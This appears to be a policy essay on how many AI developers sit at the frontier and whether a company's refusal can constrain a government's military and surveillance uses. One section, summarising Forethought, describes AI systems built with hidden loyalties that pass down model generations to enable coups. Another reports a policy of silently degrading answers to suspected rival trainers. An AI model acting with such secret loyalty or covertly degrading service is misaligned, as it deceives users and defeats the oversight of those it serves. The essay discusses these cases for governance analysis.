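The evidence that AI speeds up research is growing but hard to interpret. In July, the research group METR (2026) cited self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers two to four times as productive, but urged caution about them. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in the lines of code its staff added with Claude Mythos, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*,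 Todd thought that AI was noticeably helping researchers, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Newer figures from OpenAI make a large effect more plausible. In November 2026, it published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen (in this case OpenAI's own code). METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The figures don't show how much of the speedup came from AI doing research, or whether other developers improved as quickly.

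Faster research concentrates the market only if some developers speed up more than others. Suppose a leader is 5 points ahead of a willing rival on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, L is about 4.3 months, ignoring installation. The table shows where the two would stand a year later.

| Who speeds up | Leader's lead after a year | L after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 points | 4.3 months |
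| Only the leader, to 28 points a year | 19 points | 16.3 months |
| Both, to 28 points a year | 5 points | 2.1 months |

If every developer can use AI equally well, faster research weakens a refusal because rivals catch up sooner. This makes the public release of the best models important, because rivals can buy them and use them in their own research. A leader that keeps its best model for internal use denies its rivals that help.

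### What could increase it

Much more money is available than in 2023. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and expected to invest $660 billion in 2026. Not all of this pays for frontier models, but several companies can afford more than one attempt at building one.

Meta has done so. It was close to the leaders in 2024, fell behind in 2025, and returned in October 2026 with Muse Wonder. Amazon, which had mostly supplied computing and money to other developers, published Ergo in December. Neither company needs to earn back the cost of its models by selling access to them, because Meta makes its money from advertising and Amazon can profit from renting out the computers that run Ergo. The fixed-cost formula doesn't apply well to companies like these, because their S includes the profits of a much larger business.

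Developers in China also have customers at home that American companies can't easily serve. That market can keep several Chinese developers in business even if none could compete for customers in the United States. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have published strong models despite American limits on chip exports, and Alibaba and ByteDance are increasing their investment.

Developers that are behind can save money through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Vipra and Korinek describe an early example, Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training a small Meta model on answers from OpenAI's models. In later tests, such imitators matched the larger models on everyday questions but lacked their breadth and depth. Distillation is therefore more useful for narrowing a lead than for overtaking the leader, and it works only on models that outsiders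 can use.

Governments are also paying for AI, mostly through support for chips. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in Europe and a $47.5 billion fund in China. Some state money goes to companies that are already ahead. In October, for example, investors from the United Arab Emirates were discussing putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI. Even when a government creates a new frontier developer, it adds little to the prospects for refusal, because a state-owned company is very unlikely to refuse its own government and gives that government another supplier to switch to when a different company refuses.

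### The number near the top since 2023

Counting developers whose models pass a fixed capability threshold makes the market look more competitive every year, because models keep improving. A better rule for comparing years is to count each developer whose best public model is at least as good as the best model that was public six months earlier.

| Date | Clearly qualify | Borderline | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
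| September 2023 | OpenAI | None | 1 |
| November 2024 | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta | 01.AI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Alibaba | 5–8 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 4–6 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon | Meta, xAI | 5–7 |

The ranges are wide because no single test covers all four dates. The 2024 entry relies on the leaderboard of users' votes, where differences between models look small. Meta's model was 73 points behind OpenAI's but would still have won about 40% of comparisons between the two. The 2025 entry is a judgment based on the models then available. DeepSeek and Moonshot matched the best models of the previous June on some tests but not others. Corrigan had already written in May 2025 that DeepSeek's products rivaled American ones.

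Raschka's lags for December 2026 are 93 days behind the frontier for Moonshot and 177 for Amazon, so Amazon qualifies by less than a week. Meta probably qualifies too, because its Muse Wonder model scores only two points below Moonshot's model on the Intelligence Index. xAI was near the top in August but has no score on the current version of the index.

By this rule, the number of developers jumped between 2023 and 2024 and has stayed at about five or six since. Over the same period, Anthropic's yearly spending on computing grew about 90-fold. This fits Sutton's theory, in which budgets grow with the market while the number of serious competitors hardly changes. But the number might have stayed up only because investors were covering developers' losses, in which case it could fall quickly when the funding stops.

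Under a stricter rule that counts only developers within three months of the frontier, the number for December 2026 is only three, and Moonshot narrowly misses the cutoff. The OECD uses a looser rule that counts developers offering the best performance at some price, including low prices, and its count rose from two to eight in three years. Vipra and Korinek forecast a few developers at the top with strong competition below them, which fits both results, but they didn't expect the leaders to change places so often.

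### Three paths

| Path | Developers at the high bar (N) | Capability margin | Lag (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader pulls away | 1 | Large and growing | A year or more, and lengthening |
| A stable few | 2–4 | Small, and the leader often changes | Weeks to about six months |
| Many near-equals | 7 or more | Close to zero | Mostly the time needed for installation |

A leader could pull away if AI speeds up its research much more than its rivals', or if a financial crisis drives out the developers that rely on borrowed money. The leader could then stop a government from getting models for the most demanding uses elsewhere, and whether its refusal held would depend almost entirely on the coercion cost, K. The leader still couldn't prevent the bulk surveillance that older, cheaper models can do.

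In the scenario where a small, stable group of developers remains at the frontier, their spending grows at roughly the same pace. If one refuses and another is willing, the refusal delays a demanding use by months at most. But they could all refuse, and the odds of that are about even if three developers are each independently 80% likely to refuse. Changes at a single company also matter most in this scenario.

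Many developers would have nearly equal models if progress at the frontier slowed, or if distillation and shared research kept costs down for those behind the leaders. If eight developers were each 80% likely to refuse and decided independently, the chance that all eight would refuse is only 17%. If the government kept several models installed, as the Pentagon now does, it would not even have to wait for a replacement to be installed.

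The evidence up to December 2026 best fits a frontier with a small, stable number of developers. Three are close together at the top, with two of them ahead on the hardest work, and several others are at most six months behind. The feedback loop from AI research is the strongest reason to doubt that this will last.

The most direct sign of which path the industry is on is how long rivals take to match a new record. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 in about eight days. If nobody matched two successive records within six months, that would be good evidence that a leader was pulling away. If five or six developers regularly matched each record within weeks, the market would be moving toward many nearly equal developers.

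Because public scores leave out unreleased models, an analyst should also watch how long developers use a model internally before releasing it, and whether one company keeps announcing research results that no public model can reproduce. Measures such as pretraining loss would help if several developers published them for the same text. A sharp improvement at only one company would suggest a leader, while similar improvements at all of them would suggest a stable gap.

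Spending gives earlier but less certain signs. If computing budgets kept growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, Anthropic's budget would rise 2.4-fold relative to OpenAI's over three years. The two would then be unlikely to be equal leaders unless OpenAI used its computing much better. A failed funding round, or a large developer giving up training to license a rival's model, would be a sign that costs had outgrown revenue.

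Prices and new entrants help show whether the frontier has a few stable leaders or many developers of nearly equal ability. If the leading developers can charge well above their running costs for a year or more without losing customers, few rivals are close enough to undercut them. If a newcomer with tens of billions of dollars can't get within six months of the frontier after two years, entry has become much harder than it was for xAI, which needed 17 months.

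## Whether a few powerful companies are a safer check than none

If the number of frontier developers falls, those that remain will find it easier to refuse a government, but they will also gain more power over that government and everyone else who depends on their models. Suppose switching away from a developer would cost the government $56 million, and coercing it would cost more. The developer can then insist on any concession that costs the government less than $56 million, such as a ban on profiling residents, a tax break, or rules that keep a rival out of public contracts. The government compares the same costs in each case, so a market concentrated enough to let a developer refuse on principle also lets it hold out for its own benefit.

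### What can go wrong with a company's limits

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions but objects to the company setting them. Nobody elected its leaders, the public can't remove them, and a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the terms. Gantt's evidence is the industry's record on other promises. In 2023, seven leading AI companies pledged at the White House to test powerful models for safety before release, and by 2025 most had backed away. When Anthropic loosened its policy on when a model is too dangerous to release, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company no longer felt it made sense "to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were racing ahead. A company could give the same reason for dropping a limit on surveillance.

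Gantt adds that a costly restriction is harder to keep once a company is listed on the stock market, because its directors owe duties to shareholders. This probably overstates the pressure on Anthropic, whose legal form lets directors weigh other people's interests against profit.

Companies can also refuse for profit. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) call Anthropic's stance mostly posturing. They point out that users prefer the best model to its close competitors only about six times out of ten, so a reputation for morality is a good way to stand out. If they are right, Anthropic's limits will last only as long as its customers care about them.

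The computer scientist Andy Konwinski gives a plainer example of self-interest in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He writes that in 2026 Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. The company reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. The policy targeted rivals rather than a government, but a government agency treated this way might not know that the company had refused it anything.

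Gantt objects that a company's success in restricting the government can make a law less likely. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned little about what the Pentagon wanted to do with AI, and Congress would have had no reason to hold a hearing. Instead, Anthropic's refusal failed in public, and Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to limit military AI 18 days after the president banned the company's products. The timing fits Gantt's argument, though the dispute may not have been the only cause of the bill.

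### Whether refusing is undemocratic

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, thinks companies should not set such limits. He told Fortune (2026) that anyone who wants a defense company to go beyond the law in choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy". He also argues that even a simple restriction requires judgments about policy. If a company allows autonomous weapons only for defense, someone has to decide whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defense. Luckey wants elected leaders to make that decision because voters can remove them.

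The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) replies to Luckey that elected leaders should decide what the military does, but it doesn't follow that everyone has to help them do it. He notes that it is undemocratic states, such as China and North Korea, that claim the right to make people work on whatever the state chooses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that the Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions in its original contract and was free to sign a different one with somebody else.

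Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll is useful evidence against the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but it doesn't make the company accountable, because Anthropic could have kept the same restrictions if the result had gone the other way.

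Which of them is right depends largely on the market. If three other companies can do the job, the elected government still makes the decision, and the company that refuses only keeps itself out of the work. If nobody else can do it for five years, the company has overruled the government for longer than a presidential term. The democratic objection is weak when a refusal achieves little, and it gets stronger as the lag, L, grows.

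Even an irreplaceable company has less power than a government, as long as all it can do is withhold its product. It can't start a surveillance program, arrest anyone or send troops, and the government keeps its police, courts and budget. A company that can cut off a service in the middle of an operation has much more power, as Ukraine found when its drones lost their Starlink connections. Contracts can limit this power. Wiblin says Anthropic's contract did not let it suddenly cut off the military, even if it strongly objected to a use. A developer that has to give six months' notice can still refuse new work, but it can't decide the outcome of a battle by withdrawing its service partway through.

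### Thompson's warning

In *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues from power rather than democracy. He starts from the idea that laws matter only when someone can enforce them. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, he thinks the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company. He therefore sees only two options: Anthropic accepts a subservient position, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei.

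Wiblin accepts much of this as a prediction but says the essay slips into treating what powerful actors will do as something people should accept. He also doubts that fear of private power explains the Pentagon's behavior. A government with that fear would presumably have regulated the whole industry, but this one punished a single company over a contract and signed looser terms with its competitors.

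Thompson has since said he meant only to describe what would happen. In TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), he explained that private control of such decisions would be intolerable "to those with power", not to him. He also explained why AI makes this conflict more likely than nuclear weapons did. Nuclear weapons began as a government program. Frontier AI costs so much to develop that private companies, which own it from the start, have to sell it to everyone, and the government is one of their smaller customers.

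So far, neither of Thompson's two options has happened. Anthropic kept its restrictions, lost most of its Pentagon work, and then raised a record sum on the stock market with Amodei still in charge. Thompson could fairly answer that models aren't yet powerful enough to test his prediction, since the essay says they don't yet rival the military. If he is right, a developer's lead protects it less as the technology becomes more powerful, because the government gains more by taking control.

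### How AI could help a few people seize power

A company's leaders might also use a concentrated market to take power themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how company executives, heads of state or military officials could seize power, in a small group or alone, using AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaces these people with AI systems that obey only the leader no longer needs anyone's consent.

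An AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the public while working for someone else. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the military buys a system that has it.

A few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to break into military systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign that no opponent could match.

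The first of these matters even without a coup. In an earlier example, a ministry needed about 2,800 clerks to compile its profiles by hand. If each clerk had a 0.1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^2,800, or about 94%. If ten engineers can do the same work with a model, the chance is about 1%. Thompson similarly says that many apparent safeguards against surveillance were really just the effort it took. A company's refusal partly replaces the thousands of smaller refusals that a government no longer has to overcome when it uses AI.

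If the state ran a single AI project, no outside company could constrain the government by refusing to take part. Forethought thinks such a project would also make a coup more likely. Its staff would know far more than outsiders about hiding loyalties in a model, so nobody else could reliably check their work. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models, and any flaw would affect every system the government used. Forethought concedes that a single project could reduce racing between developers and make models easier to protect from theft. But several companies with different owners at least have the skill to examine one another's models, and some reason to report what they find.

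### Why buying from several companies weakens each refusal

Forethought advises governments to buy critical AI from several independent providers. The providers also need to use different developers' models, because if three drone makers design their products with the same model, a secret loyalty in that model could end up in all of their drones.

Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of supplying a secretly loyal model. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is disloyal is 5%. With three suppliers that each run a third of the force, the chance that at least two thirds of it is disloyal falls to about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one third is disloyal rises to about 14%. Using several suppliers therefore works if a third of the force isn't enough for a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed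 out of the way, so the other two thirds have to be able and willing to intervene.

The same advice weakens every refusal, because a government that keeps several developers' models installed, as the Pentagon now does, can switch between them almost immediately.

Forethought also recommends contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects, arguing that such terms would last because a government can't change them alone. In 2026 the Pentagon avoided this constraint by dropping Anthropic and signing with companies whose terms it preferred. Following the advice to buy from several providers makes such a switch easier, which weakens each provider's veto.

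Both kinds of protection can work together if the government needs several models to agree before it acts, rather than letting any one of them do the job. Suppose three developers' models each have an independent 80% chance of rejecting an illegal order:

- If any one model can carry out the order, the chance that all three reject it is 0.8³, or about 51%.
- If all three have to approve it, the chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

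This system also blocks more lawful orders by mistake. If each model wrongly rejects 2% of lawful orders, the three together block about 6%. A military might accept that error rate for orders to use autonomous weapons inside its own country, but not for routine work. A government that wants unrestricted use won't set up such a system voluntarily, so a legislature would probably have to require it.

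### Markets of one, three and eight developers

The table compares three markets in which the developers have nearly equal models and each developer independently has an 80% chance of refusing a particular use.

| Question | One developer | Three developers | Eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a refusal hold? | Yes, unless the government coerces the company | Only if all three refuse (51%) | Only if all eight refuse (17%) |
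| Can one company dictate terms? | Yes, up to what coercion would cost the government | Rarely, unless the others lack capacity | No |
| Can the state capture the supply? | Yes, by capturing one company | It needs one for its own use, and all three to control everyone's access | It needs one for its own use, and all eight to control everyone's access |
| Can outsiders see what was agreed? | Only if the company or the government reveals it | Sometimes, and they can compare contracts | There are more contracts to compare, but each gets less attention |

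The two parts of the third question lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the government has a 30% chance of capturing any given developer, meaning the company no longer wants to refuse its demands.

| Developers | Chance the government captures at least one | Chance it captures all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 94% | Less than 0.01% |

With eight developers, the government will almost certainly find a company that does what it wants. But journalists, courts and opposition parties will almost certainly still have access to a frontier model from a company the government doesn't control, which they may need to investigate the government or defend themselves against it.

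An analyst should check that the suppliers are really separate before using either table. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Claude also runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that are common across the federal government. An agency that buys AI from all three might still depend on Anthropic.

On the fourth question, disclosure rules matter more than the number of companies. Lawyers could compare Google's Pentagon contract with OpenAI's only because parts of both had become public. With only one developer, there is no second contract to compare, and the company and the government may both prefer to keep the terms quiet.

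A market with a single developer is the most dangerous of the three for the public. The developer's refusal could stop a government completely, but the public would be relying on one company's leaders, and if they gave in or sought power themselves, nobody else could match their models. The choice between three developers and eight is closer. Eight is better if the law already forbids the worst uses, because no company can dictate terms and the government can't control everyone's access. Without such a law, having three developers gives a reasonable chance of at least delaying those uses, while having eight gives very little.

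### Laws that bind every supplier

Thompson, Gantt, and Sanders and Schneier disagree about Anthropic, but all of them want Congress to set the limits. A law binds the government however many developers there are. It also narrows what contracts for "any lawful use" allow, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer lawful.

Goodwin and Salem suggest that such a law could either bar contractors from providing AI with autonomous-weapon or mass-surveillance capabilities, or require the Defense Department to certify that it isn't using AI for those purposes. They cite Section 889, a 2018 law that restricts government purchases from certain Chinese companies. Certification looks more practical for general-purpose models, since almost any model that can summarize intelligence reports can also sort through residents' browsing records. But certification depends on the department being honest,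 so it would need inspections and penalties.

Congress considered several bills in 2026, including the AI Guardrails Act in March (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) and a June bill to regulate the Pentagon's use of AI (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee also put rules on AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the yearly defense bill (Arms Control Association, 2026).

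| Proposal | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March 17 | Bans using AI to spy on Americans | Bans killing without human authorization | Bans launch by AI |
| Gillibrand, June 2 | Bans mass surveillance | Bans developing offensive, fully autonomous weapons | Bans AI for targeting or launch |
| Senate committee, June 10 | Less specific than the Democratic senators' other bills | Allows them, with human supervision, a way to stop them and records of how they choose targets | Bans AI from deciding on a launch |

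The committee's version was the most likely to become law because the committee's Republican majority accepted it and the defense bill usually passes. It is also the weakest on surveillance, the use that existing models are most clearly good enough for, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for strong limits in the final bill.

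The bans may also be looser than they sound. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls it misleading to say that the proposed legislation would prohibit military use of AI. Slotkin's bill, for example, forbids autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's own directive already uses that standard, which the Arms Control Association notes has never been clearly defined. Such a law would let the government interpret its own limits, much as OpenAI's contract does.

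Executive rules are easier to make than laws, but a new president can replace them as easily as a new board can revise a company's policy. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era directive centered on civil rights and privacy.

Laws take longer and usually pass only after a scandal. Gantt's example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. Congress amended it in 2008 after the National Security Agency spied on Americans. Anthropic seems to accept that the law should come first. When the government made it disable its newest models in June, the company said such limits belonged in a "statutory process".

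### Disclosure, independent research and protection from retaliation

A legislature could require the government to publish the permitted uses and restrictions in every major AI contract, with secret details removed. This would answer Gantt's worry about restrictions that nobody votes on, and it would have settled the argument over what OpenAI signed. For work too sensitive to publish, Forethought suggests sharing the information with legislators from all major parties and with independent auditors, and protecting employees who report abuse. Since Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, an official who could safely report a violation might have been a better check than the contract.

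Some proposals would reduce dependence on companies. Goodwin and Salem want career civil servants to build the government's most important AI systems. That would end vendors' power to dictate terms, but also their power to refuse. The civil servants could refuse instead, if they had secure jobs and enough of them were still needed. Konwinski proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with enough computing power to work near the frontier. Researchers could go there if their employer gave in to a government, so a government would gain less by coercing that employer. But if the commons published its models, governments could use them too.

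Sanders and Schneier also want stronger legal protection for companies in procurement disputes. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic shows why by letting the department treat even openly stated limits as a supply chain risk. Congress could change the law to prevent that. The department could still stop buying from the company, but it couldn't forbid its contractors to buy from it.

This protection would help most in a market with many developers. If it raised each developer's chance of refusing from 80% to 95%, a lone developer would be only 15 percentage points more likely to refuse. With eight independent developers, the chance that all of them refuse would rise from 17% to 66%.
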